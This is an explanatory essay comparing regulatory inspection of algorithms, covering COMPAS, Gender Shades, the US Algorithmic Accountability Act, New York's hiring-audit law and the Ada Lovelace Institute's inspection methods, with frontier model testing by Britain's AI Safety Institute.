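# Regulatory inspection of algorithms and the testing of frontier AI models: two traditions, 2019 to 2026

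## What it means to inspect an algorithm and to test a model

Software now decides, or helps decide, which job applicants a recruiter sees, which defendants wait for trial in jail and which video a teenager watches next. Public authorities have developed two ways of checking such software. Between 2019 and 2022, lawmakers, regulators and research institutes in Britain, the United States and the European Union proposed that regulators inspect algorithms, or require audits of them, and act on any violations or harm they find. In November 2023, the British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and other governments set up their own. These institutes test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, mostly with the developers' consent, and have no enforcement powers.

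### The terms

An algorithmic system is software that ranks, recommends, scores or decides, together with its data and the organisation that runs it. The definition includes the organisation because the same scoring program may do little damage where staff read every application and a great deal where they read only the ten highest-scoring ones.

An algorithm audit is an examination of an algorithmic system by someone other than its builders, against a stated question or standard. *Examining the Black Box*, a 2020 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that works on data and AI, distinguishes two exercises that people call audits. A bias audit measures whether a system treats groups of people differently, usually by comparing its inputs with its outputs. A regulatory inspection is broader. A regulator, or sometimes a professional auditor, checks whether the system complies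 with rules or norms, and may read documents, question developers, demand data and look at code. Inspectors rely on statutory power, an authority's legal right to demand information or access, with a penalty for refusal.

An impact assessment is a documented study of a system's likely or actual effects, usually written by the organisation that builds or uses the system. In Canada, for example, federal officials who use automated decision systems have had to fill in an online questionnaire since April 2020. Their answers determine the system's level of risk, and any further duties depend on that level.

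A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, often done before release. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) lists four techniques. Testers can ask a model large sets of questions and mark the answers automatically. They can have experts probe it and try to break its safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. They can run uplift studies, which measure whether a person with the model gets further with a harmful task than a person with a search engine. They can also give the model tools, such as a web browser, and see what it can do by itself.

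### Auditing from the outside

The case for inspecting algorithms grew out of work by people who had no right to inspect them, but the underlying problem is older than the internet platforms. In 1960 American Airlines launched SABRE, a computer reservation system that travel agents came to use to book flights with most airlines. Employees noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they put American's own flights first. The company's president, Robert Crandall, later told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for having built the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the regulator, responded with a rule that anyone who asked could have the criteria a reservation system used to order flights, and the weight of each.

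In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues used this episode to ask how the public could learn the same sort of thing about Google, YouTube or Netflix. They proposed borrowing the audit study from social science. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had developed this type of field experiment in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In the job-market version, researchers send employers CVs that differ only in the name, such as "Emily" or "Lakisha", and compare the replies.

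Theirs is a methods paper, and they tested no platform. They worked through five designs for an algorithm audit and the trouble with each:

- A researcher could read the code. Companies guard it as a trade secret, and reading it may not help much anyway, because behaviour depends on the data that the code meets. Expert programmers had disagreed in public about what one openly published piece of Reddit's ranking code did.
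- Researchers could survey users about what a platform showed them, but people misremember, and a sample may miss the very group that suffers.
- Scraping, in which a program sends a platform repeated requests and records the results, tends to breach the platform's terms of service.
- With "sock puppets", programs that pose as users, researchers gain experimental control. They also feed the platform false data, and take on more legal risk.
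- Real people, paid or volunteer, could act as testers. Sandvig and his co-authors thought this the most promising design.

The legal risk came from the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and, as Sandvig and colleagues read it, lets a website's operator define what is authorised. One of them had received legal advice that this kind of scraping was almost certainly illegal. They objected that a method society had tolerated when it wasted honest landlords' time had become a possible crime once the target was a computer. They called for "regulation toward auditability", meaning legal exceptions for public-interest audits and funding for a standing body to carry them out. American district courts later held that researchers who probe a system for discrimination do not violate the act merely by breaching terms of service.

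Two studies in the following years showed how much outsiders could still find. The American investigative newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score sold by the company Northpointe that courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016, describes how the reporters got the data. Florida has strong open-records laws, so they asked the sheriff of Broward County for the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014, 18,610 people in all. They kept the pretrial cases, matched them with criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted anyone arrested for a new crime within two years as a reoffender. COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend.

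Northpointe rejected the charge of bias and appealed to a different definition of fairness. ProPublica's own tables support both sides. Among the defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend, so by that measure a high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Both results can hold because 51% of the Black defendants in the table were rearrested, compared with 39% of the white defendants (arithmetic from ProPublica's counts). When base rates differ, no imperfect score can give two groups the same reliability of high ratings, the same rate of false alarms and the same rate of missed reoffenders at once. Someone has to choose which of these the law should protect. An auditor can supply the numbers but has no authority to make that choice, and Sandvig and colleagues had already pointed out that no agreed "accounting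 standard" for algorithms existed.

The other study, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested commercial software that labels a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the usual test images hid errors because most showed lighter-skinned people. They built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians in three African and three European countries, had a dermatologist assign the final skin-type labels, and ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. IBM's product misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no product's error rate for lighter-skinned men was above 0.8%. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained the gap, so the researchers repeated the analysis on the South African portraits alone, which were of good quality and covered the widest range of skin types,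 and found the same pattern.

None of these people had a legal right to inspect the systems they studied. Buolamwini and Gebru used the companies' public interfaces, whose documentation did not mention what data the products were trained on. ProPublica relied on a state's records law to get the scores from a sheriff's office. According to *Machine Bias*, the ProPublica news story that accompanied the analysis, Northpointe gave the reporters the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

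Whether companies fixed the errors also depended on their goodwill. When Raji and Buolamwini re-ran the face test about a year later, all three companies had released new versions, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. That is a good result for a published audit, but the companies acted because of publicity or competition, and a company less worried about either could have done nothing. An outside test also examines only a system's output, so it cannot show why the system errs or what staff do with its answers. The proposals for inspection were meant to fill these gaps by giving the job to someone a company could not refuse.

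### Inspection and evaluation side by side

The table compares regulatory inspection, as its proponents designed it, with model evaluation, as AISI began to practise it in 2024. The first column describes a plan more than an established practice, because in 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute could find few examples of regulators inspecting algorithms.

| | Regulatory inspection | Model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
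| What is examined | A system in use, with its data, staff and procedures | A model and its safeguards, apart from most of the products built on it |
| When | After deployment, possibly again and again | Before and after release |
| Against what standard | A law or norm, such as equality or data protection law | Measured ability, compared with experts, other models or a search engine |
| By whom | A regulator or professional auditor | A government institute, an outside contractor or the developer |
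| Right of access | Statutory power | The developer's agreement |
| After a bad result | An order, a fine or other enforcement | Feedback to the developer, which decides about release |

Suppose a large employer uses software to score CVs, and its recruiters read only those in the top tenth. A bias auditor could submit matched CVs with different names and compare the scores. An inspector with statutory power would start with the same test. She could then demand the records of past applicants to see who fell below the cutoff, ask the developers what data they trained the software on, and sit with the recruiters to learn whether they ever override a score. She would use this evidence to check whether the employer had broken discrimination law. If it had, she could order a change, and the employer could appeal, because the law was public before the inspection.

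In April 2024 AISI tested publicly available frontier models in four areas: cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems (*Fourth progress report*, 2024). Depending on the task, the testers recorded whether a model complied with a harmful request, answered correctly, or finished a job such as a coding challenge. A second language model did some of the marking, and AISI (2024) compared its marks with those of human graders on a subset of items where necessary. Such results are useful for showing change over time. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of the language models AISI examined rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

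Such a score does not require anyone to act, and no law limits how well a chatbot may answer questions about microbiology. AISI does not declare any system safe, and it accepts no responsibility for a developer's decision to release one. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, which is sensible for an examiner but would be odd for a legal standard. AISI's access to models also depended on promises from developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* recounts that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to give AISI their latest models before release. They did so ahead of the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where Britain launched AISI.

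Each examination can also miss the problems that the other is meant to find. If the employer's CV software ran on one of those chatbot models, testing whether the model helps with weapons would not show how the software ranks applicants, and an inspector of the hiring process would have no reason to test the model's knowledge of microbiology.

### How separate the two are

"Two traditions" is an analyst's grouping, and a rough one, because researchers in each freely use the other's methods. In early 2024 AISI published an experiment in which its researchers invented profiles of teenagers, varied only the sex or the parents' occupations, and had a language model, playing the part of a friend, recommend a career. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents,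 the figures were 13% and 74%. The method is the same as in the study with matched CVs, but here a safety institute applied it to a chatbot. In Gender Shades, which comes from the inspection tradition, Buolamwini and Gebru put a fixed set of test items with known answers to a model through its interface. Many model evaluations work this way, although Buolamwini and Gebru were looking for unequal treatment rather than dangerous ability.

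People and institutions also link the two traditions. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), AISI's founding document from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, names the Ada Lovelace Institute among the bodies whose work AISI's tests of societal impact would build on. Rumman Chowdhury, who had earlier led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, worked with AISI for a time. *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), a note from the British technology trade body techUK, describes her departure as a notable loss.

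The claim that governments could have adopted inspection in 2023 but bypassed it holds only if a usable method existed by then, and the founders of the safety institutes knew of it and chose otherwise. There is reason to doubt that such a method existed. As late as December 2021, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* reported little agreement about what an inspection should involve. The mention of the Ada Lovelace Institute in DSIT's paper shows only that officials knew of the organisation, not that they had weighed its proposals for inspection. DSIT's statement that AISI "is not a regulator" does not show whether anyone had considered making it one.

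## The Algorithmic Accountability Act and New York's bias audits, 2019 to 2026

American lawmakers began trying to regulate algorithms before there was an agreed way to inspect them. In April 2019 Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require large companies to study the effects of their own decision-making software. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would write the rules and enforce them. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but it has never left committee. New York City went further on one point in 2021, when it passed a law requiring employers to get an outside audit before they use software to screen job applicants.

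### The bill of 2019

The bill followed bad publicity for Facebook and Amazon. In April 2019, Euronews (2019) reported that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had sued Facebook, alleging that it let advertisers target ads by age, race and gender. A recent study had also found that Facebook's system steered housing and job ads towards particular groups when advertisers had not asked for it. The previous October, Reuters had reported that Amazon gave up on an experimental recruiting tool after its staff found that it marked down women's CVs.

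Wyden argued in his speech introducing the bill (Congressional Record, 2019) that because people write an algorithm's calculations and supply its data, the software can discriminate as much as the people it replaces. He said neither companies nor the government did enough to check for this. He proposed a mild remedy, in which companies would "take a hard look at their own technologies" and correct what they found, and he insisted that he did not want to slow the adoption of algorithms. The Amazon case supports this approach, since the company's own people found the fault, but it also shows the approach's limit, since the public learned of the fault only because some of them talked to a reporter.

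The 2019 bill would have covered companies with average annual receipts above $50 million, companies that held personal information on more than a million people or devices, and data brokers of any size. These companies would have had to assess each "high-risk automated decision system" and separately assess how well their information systems protected personal data. They could have chosen whether to publish the results and would not have had to report them to the FTC.

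The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of data, objected that the definition of "high-risk" covered too many kinds of system. In *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019), it urged Congress to study what accountability required before legislating on the basis of what it called the precautionary principle. The objection to the definition was partly justified, because a system counted as high-risk if, among other things, it posed a significant risk of biased decisions. A company therefore had to judge how likely a system was to be biased before it knew whether it had to check for bias.

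### What changed in 2022

Senator Tammy Baldwin's office said in *Senator Baldwin Co-Sponsors Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* that the sponsors rewrote the bill after talking to dozens of experts, advocacy groups and others. The new version clarified which algorithms and companies the bill covered, required companies to report to the FTC, and provided the agency with staff to review the reports.

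| | Bill of 2019 | Senate bills of 2022, 2023 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Receipts above $50 million, data on over a million people or devices, or a data broker | Similar receipts and data tests, or equity above $250 million, plus smaller firms that supply such companies |
| What triggers an assessment | A "high-risk" system | Software used in a "critical decision" from a list |
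| Role for outsiders | Consultation, if reasonably possible | Consultation, to the extent possible |
| Report to the FTC | None | A summary before deployment and one every year |
| Public information | Whatever the company chose to publish | A searchable FTC repository and a yearly overview |
| New FTC staff | None | At least 50 in a new Bureau of Technology and 25 more for enforcement |

The Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (US Congress, 2025) is nearly unchanged from the 2023 version, with the same definitions and thresholds. The 2025 House bill is worded differently. Congress Docket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*, an unofficial summary, describes a "covered algorithm" that uses machine learning or similar techniques. The Senate's definition is wider and covers any software or process that uses computation and whose result "serves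 as a basis for a decision or judgment", so a spreadsheet formula would count. Only passive infrastructure, such as web hosting or data storage, is exempt.

The bill covers only critical decisions, meaning those with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's access to certain services, or on the cost, terms or availability of those services. The services are education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, finance, health care, housing and legal services, and the FTC could add comparable ones. Wyden had told the Senate in 2019 that algorithms could send people to jail, but criminal justice is not on the list, and the FTC has no authority over courts. The bill would probably not have covered COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica investigated. The FTC also has no jurisdiction over banks, so the bill would cover a mortgage broker's scoring software but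 not a bank's.

### What a company would have to do

Take the large employer from the previous section, whose software scores CVs, and suppose that it bought the software from a firm with receipts of $8 million a year. The bill covers the employer because of its size. It also covers the supplier, because a firm with receipts above $5 million (or equity above $25 million) has duties of its own if it expects a large company to use its system in a critical decision. The employer would have to assess its hiring process before it introduced the software and again while using it. Among other things, its staff would have to:

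- describe the hiring process that the software replaces, including its known faults;
- test how well the software performs, and compare the test results with its performance on real applicants;
- compare its performance across race, sex, age, disability and several other characteristics, alone and in combination, as far as the employer has the information;
- record where the data came from, why they chose it, and whether people consented to its use;
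- examine whether applicants receive notice, can opt out, and can find out which factors would have changed the result;
- identify likely serious harms and what they did about them, and justify any harm that they left in place.

They would also have to consult employees and outsiders, such as advocates for affected groups, and record any advice they rejected and why. All of this applies "to the extent possible", a phrase that recurs through the bill, but they would have to list whatever proved infeasible and explain why, for example because the supplier would not share information about the software.

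This questionnaire is demanding, and some of it covers information an outside auditor could not obtain. For example, an auditor who submits matched CVs to a scoring program cannot learn what advice the program's owner rejected. The duty to act on the answers is weaker. A company must "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" a likely material harm in a timely manner, so one that tried and failed would have complied.

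### What the regulator would see

The company would carry out the assessment, and the FTC would receive a summary. The summary would include the test methods and results, any differences in performance between groups, the sources of the data, the harms the company identified and its steps against them. It would not have to include the advice the company rejected or its reasons for leaving a known harm in place, which an inspector would probably ask for first. The FTC could require more if it judged the additions essential to consumer protection.

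The company would keep the full assessment on file until three years after it stopped using the system. Under Section 4(c), nothing in the Act would require it to disclose more than the summary. The FTC could still use its ordinary powers to demand the file in an investigation, but it would first need grounds to open one, and its main source of grounds would be the company's own summary. A company that chose an easy test could report the result accurately, and the FTC would not know what a harder test might have shown.

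The public would see even less. The repository would name the company, the decision and the category it falls under. As far as possible, it would also list any uses that the company publicly prohibits, the sources of the data and the type of metric used to judge performance. It would link to instructions for contesting a decision, but would not include test results. A rejected applicant could learn that an employer scores CVs by software, and what type of metric the employer uses to judge that software, but not whether women score lower than men. The yearly overview would give trends and anonymised lessons.

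If a company broke the rules, the FTC could treat the violation as an unfair or deceptive practice. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents, but the bill gives individuals no right to sue. The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that, so a bill enacted in early 2027 might not bind anyone until 2031.

### Self-examination or outside auditors

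By 2023 the sponsors were describing the bill as a way to make these systems more transparent. The press release from Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists harms such as hospital software that understated the needs of Black patients and hiring tools that discriminated against women. It also stresses that the bill would cover generative AI when companies use it in critical decisions. Congresswoman Yvette Clarke's office (2025) added that the bill would let consumers make informed choices about automated decisions, but a job applicant who learns that an employer uses scoring software may have few other employers to choose from.

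Advocates for the people affected mostly backed the bill but hoped for more. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington privacy group, has supported it since 2019 and endorsed the latest version (EPIC 2025). Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports called the 2023 version "an important foundation", and Senator Jeff Merkley, a co-sponsor, called it "step one".

Some researchers thought the law should not rely on companies to assess themselves. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, two of whom had run the face-recognition audits, recommended that the law require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards, and that key findings be disclosed so that others could check them. A company has an interest in the result of an audit it pays for, and a stronger interest if it conducts the audit itself.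 The EU chose outside auditors for the largest online platforms. The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (US Congress, 2025), a separate bill that Clarke introduced in the House, would require evaluation before and after deployment and allow individuals to sue.

One decent reply is that the Algorithmic Accountability Act leaves room for auditors, since it names independent auditing as one way to consult outsiders, but a company can satisfy the same clause by soliciting feedback. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst gave another in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), where he argued that assessments are useful even when companies do them with mixed motives. They make engineers think about harm early, when a design is still easy to change, and they leave a written record that regulators can learn from. This seems right, but it supports the bill more as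 a way to learn how companies build and test these systems than as a way to catch a company with something to hide.

The New York Times reported in May 2023 that the trade group BSA, the Software Alliance, considered the independent audits required by New York's law infeasible because the field was so young and had no settled standards or professional oversight. The same objection applies to any law that requires outside audits.

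### Where the federal bills stand

Every version of the bill has stalled in committee. *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), an entry in the legislation database LegiScan, lists the first Senate bill as dead. LegiScan's *US HB6580* (2022) shows that the 2022 House bill died in committee with 40 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans. *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), from AGORA's archive of AI laws and proposals, lists the third attempt as defunct.

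The current Senate bill had eight sponsors, all Democrats, when Wyden introduced it in June 2025, down from twelve in 2023. As of early September 2026, LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) recorded no action on it after its referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. At the end of August 2026, LegiScan showed that Clarke's House bill, with 31 Democratic sponsors, had been in the Energy and Commerce Committee since September 2025. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

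A fifth attempt would start from a better position because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Those majorities could move the bill out of committee, but they fall short of the 60 votes that most Senate bills need to overcome a filibuster and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. No Republican has sponsored any of the versions described here.

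### New York's Local Law 144

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began to enforce it on 5 July 2023, after two postponements. An employer or employment agency may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer or agency must publish a summary of the results on its website and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation.

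An auditor is not independent if she helped develop or distribute the tool, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a financial stake in either. The employer may still pay for the audit. The law partly meets what Costanza-Chock and her co-authors had asked for, but it leaves a large gap because it sets no standard that a tool can fail.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate (the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward) divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 210 of 1,000 women (21%), the men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity.

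Federal guidelines on employee selection, dating from 1978, generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, which an employer may then have to justify. The tool in the example, at 0.70, falls below that threshold. New York's law does not adopt the threshold, so the employer meets its duty by posting the ratio on its website and may keep using the tool. Any consequence would have to come from a separate discrimination claim, in which the posted ratio could be used as evidence.

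The ratio also does not show whether the tool picks people who do the job well, and the required calculations leave out age and disability. For tools that give a score instead of a yes or no, the city's rules have the auditor compare the shares of each group that score above the median, which can miss large gaps among the top scorers. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median, the published audit would show an impact ratio for women of 0.48 / 0.52, or 0.92, which is close to parity. But if recruiters read only the top tenth of applicants, and that tenth consists of 140 men and 60 women, a woman's chance of being read is 0.43 times a man's.

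An employer must first decide whether the law covers its tool. The tool must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the department's rules define narrowly. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. A company whose recruiters give the score the same weight as several other factors does not have to commission an audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group that had endorsed the federal bill, thought the city had watered down the law.

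### Who complied

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked compliance with the law from a job applicant's position. Their 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires and noted how hard they were to find. They found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5% of the sample, and transparency notices from 13. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.80.

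An employer with no posted audit may be violating the law, may use no such software, or may have decided that its recruiters do not rely on the software enough for the law to apply. These cases cannot be distinguished from outside, so the study does not show that the 370 or so employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. The scarcity of bad results is also ambiguous. Most hiring tools may have little bias, or employers with poor results may have chosen not to publish them. That choice would be rational, since a published impact ratio of 0.70 might be used in a discrimination suit, while the fine for not publishing starts at no more than $500. The study reported that, according to auditors, some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This supports the second explanation but does not show how often it happens.

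The students had no power to ask an employer what software it used, but the department did. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of how the department had used its authority. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. The auditors made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department's staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

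Even if some of the seventeen potential problems were not real violations, the gap between seventeen and one is large for two reviews of the same evidence. It suggests that much of the failure lay in enforcement, since a regulator with legal powers had the material and missed most of the problems. Relying on complaints also suits this law badly, because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, and employers were failing to post the notice that would tell them.

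The city also has no list of employers that use these tools, so neither the students nor the Comptroller's auditors could start with the companies that were required to have an audit. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would create something like that list through its yearly filings and public repository. But a company that decided the bill's definitions did not cover it could stay off the list, and the FTC would have to search for such companies.

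## The Ada Lovelace Institute's methods for inspecting algorithms, 2020 to 2021

New York City began to enforce its hiring law before anyone had settled how a regulator should examine software. In 2020, while the British government was planning a law on harmful material online, the Ada Lovelace Institute tried to work out what an inspector would look at, and how, before Parliament gave anyone the job.

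### Two terms for four activities

The Ada Lovelace Institute published *Examining the Black Box* in April 2020 with DataKind UK, a charity that relies on volunteer data scientists. After reading the literature and talking to experts, the two organisations concluded that people were using two terms, "algorithm audit" and "algorithmic impact assessment", for four different activities.

| Activity | Usual term | What the examiner asks | When | Origin |
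|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Algorithm audit | Does the system treat groups differently? | After deployment | Social-science audit studies |
| Regulatory inspection | Algorithm audit | Does the system comply with rules or norms? | After deployment, possibly again and again | Regulatory audits in other fields, such as finance |
| Algorithmic risk assessment | Impact assessment | What might the system do to society? | Before deployment, possibly continuing | Environmental and data protection assessments |
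| Algorithmic impact evaluation | Impact assessment | What did the system do to a population? | After deployment | Evaluations of public policy |

The Canadian government's questionnaire is a risk assessment. The report's example of an impact evaluation came from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff began seeing a risk score in 2016 when deciding whether to investigate a call about a child. In 2018 Stanford researchers compared outcomes before and after the change. They found that decisions to investigate had become moderately more accurate and decisions not to investigate slightly less accurate, with no large or consistent differences between racial groups. Other reviews of the tool disagreed, and some critics worried that the Stanford study had given such scoring enough credibility to spread.

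The Institute separated bias audits from regulatory inspections because "audit" meant different things to different people. Computer scientists thought of a field experiment with matched CVs, which tests one hypothesis, while most other people thought of a financial audit, in which a professional goes through everything. A minister who promised algorithm audits could therefore deliver much less than the public expected. Under New York's 2021 law, for example, an employer that has paid for a table of impact ratios can truthfully call its software audited.

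An outsider can run a bias audit without the company's help, but finding that a system treats men and women alike does not show whether it discriminates against disabled people or breaks data protection law. Inspecting the whole system requires the company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

The Institute acknowledged that regulators had no developed method for this second exercise, and it doubted that one method would work for both content moderation and high-frequency trading. It left open what powers and skills regulators would need and how they could learn from one another's failures.

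The vocabulary caught on among people working on the subject. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a group of campaigning organisations that included Demos and the Open Rights Group came to prefer "inspection" to "audit", and Britain's competition regulator cited the report in January 2021. Practice changed more slowly. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, collected more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments and found that audits of the algorithms governments use were still mostly ad hoc, carried out by bodies such as the state auditors of Sweden, the Netherlands and France.

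### Policies, processes and outcomes

The Institute then held expert workshops on inspecting algorithms in pricing, social media and recruitment, each with a partner organisation, according to its *Response to the Competition and Markets Authority call for information* (2021). It held the first, on social media, on 6 August 2020 with Reset, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on the big platforms. Regulators, policymakers, academics, data scientists and campaigners discussed how they would inspect a platform's handling of false claims about COVID-19.

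Coronavirus misinformation was a good test case because seven companies, including Facebook, Google and Twitter, had issued a joint statement in March 2020 promising to fight it. The briefing on the workshop, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inspecting algorithms in social media platforms*, compared that promise with what outsiders had found. In May 2020 half of the people polled by Ofcom, the communications regulator, said they came across false or misleading information about the virus every week. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the BBC counted over 80 million interactions on public Facebook pages with websites known for coronavirus disinformation, compared with about 12 million for the US Centers for Disease Control and the World Health Organization. The campaign group Avaaz followed 100 pieces of misinformation that had drawn an estimated 117 million views on Facebook, and found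 that 41% carried no warning label.

These figures establish that a lot of misinformation circulated. They say little about the part that Facebook's algorithms played, since users also seek out and share such material by themselves. To get further, the participants wanted three kinds of evidence from inside the company:

- Policies: what the platform counts as harmful, why, and what it intends to do about it.
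- Processes: how people and software carry out the policy, including who writes the moderators' guidelines, which languages the teams cover and how much money the company spends.
- Outcomes: figures on harmful content and the action taken, such as the share of removals that a person reviewed and the number of appeals.

A post claiming that 5G masts spread the virus, the most common type of false claim in Ofcom's survey, could stay up for a week for different reasons. The platform's policy may not cover such claims. The policy may cover them, but the post may be in a language that no moderator reads. Or the moderators may be working properly, but the recommendation software may spread the post faster than they can review it. The company would have to fix a different problem in each case, but an outsider could not tell from the post which problem it was.

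The participants listed seven ways to get evidence: documents, the company's own metrics, live data through a programming interface, datasets, interviews, code, and tests set by the inspector. They wanted interviews with engineers and moderators because regulators usually meet a company's lawyers and policy staff. Each method has a weakness. For example, metrics are not independently checked, a dataset is a snapshot that the company may have selected, and employees may not speak freely about their employer. An inspector would need to combine several methods, for example to compare the written policy with a moderator's account.

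The Institute therefore recommended compulsory powers, with fines for companies that fail to hand over evidence on time, and a right to bring in outside experts. British regulators already had some similar powers. The data protection regulator could obtain a warrant to enter premises and operate equipment, and the financial regulator could require a report from a third party. Participants raised risks, including that large companies might capture the regulator and that less democratic governments might copy the powers to suppress speech.

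The harder problem was that inspectors had no rule to enforce. Much misinformation was legal to publish, and the Institute acknowledged that no British regulation yet set out how platforms should handle it. An inspector could at most hold a company to its own promises, and a company could protect itself by promising less.

### Six methods

By December 2021 the government had published a draft Online Safety Bill that would give Ofcom, as the regulator, power to demand information. Parliament had yet to debate the bill, and the final powers came later. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's second report, lead author Aneesh Pappu and his colleagues examined which technical methods Ofcom could use. They reviewed published work, starting from the five audit designs that Sandvig and colleagues had set out in 2014 and from *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), which reviewed over 500 articles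 and identified 62 algorithm audits. Their main change to the 2014 list was to treat access through a programming interface as a separate method.

The Institute had two kinds of software in mind. Moderation software removes or flags content, either by matching it against a database of known material or by predicting from past examples whether it is harmful. Recommendation software picks what each user sees next. A common technique, collaborative filtering, finds users whose past ratings resemble yours and shows you what they liked.

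#### Code audit

An auditor with access to the code can read it, run it on chosen inputs, or work from pseudocode, a plain-English account of each step. This shows what the designers intended, such as which facts about a user count most and, if the system learns from data, what quantity it is designed to maximise.

A regulator who reads a platform's code will probably not find the harm there. Collaborative filtering can lead a teenager from one diet video to a hundred even if no line of code mentions diets, because the pattern comes from other users' behaviour. The codebases are also so large that individual engineers rarely understand the whole platform. Pappu and his colleagues thought a regulator would learn roughly as much from reading the code as from interviewing the people who wrote it.

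The method works better on a small, self-contained system. Matthews and colleagues (2019), computer scientists helped by public defenders and forensic specialists, examined software that courts relied on to match DNA and found an undisclosed function that dropped some of the data. This could lead the software to include people whose DNA did not match. Australia's competition regulator took the hotel-booking site Trivago to court for misleading consumers, and computer scientists reviewed the site's ranking algorithm and explained to the court which features decided a hotel offer's position. Of the audits in the report, the Trivago case comes closest to what the Institute meant by inspection, because a public authority was enforcing an existing law and experts could look inside the system.

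A legal power would matter more for code audits than for any other method, because researchers have hardly ever seen a platform's code. Ofcom could order a platform to write pseudocode for its recommendation system at little cost, but would need its own engineers to check that the pseudocode matched the code.

#### User survey

Anyone can survey people about what they see on a platform, as Ofcom did during the pandemic. Its respondents named social media as the biggest source of misinformation. Such surveys help a regulator decide where to look first.

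People tend to give the answers they think an interviewer wants. Sandvig and colleagues noted that when researchers check people's answers against what they did, error rates can reach 50% on questions where respondents feel pressure to answer one way. Respondents can also report only the misinformation they recognised, so someone who believed the story about 5G masts would not count it. A survey cannot separate what the software did from what users chose.

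Legal power adds almost nothing to a survey of a platform's users, since nobody needs the platform's permission to question them. Ofcom's advantage would be money, because recruiting enough children or members of a small minority is expensive.

#### Scraping audit

A scraping program can gather far more data than a person could. In one of Sandvig's examples, a journalist at *The Atlantic* used one to request Netflix pages one after another and counted 76,897 "micro-genres" of film.

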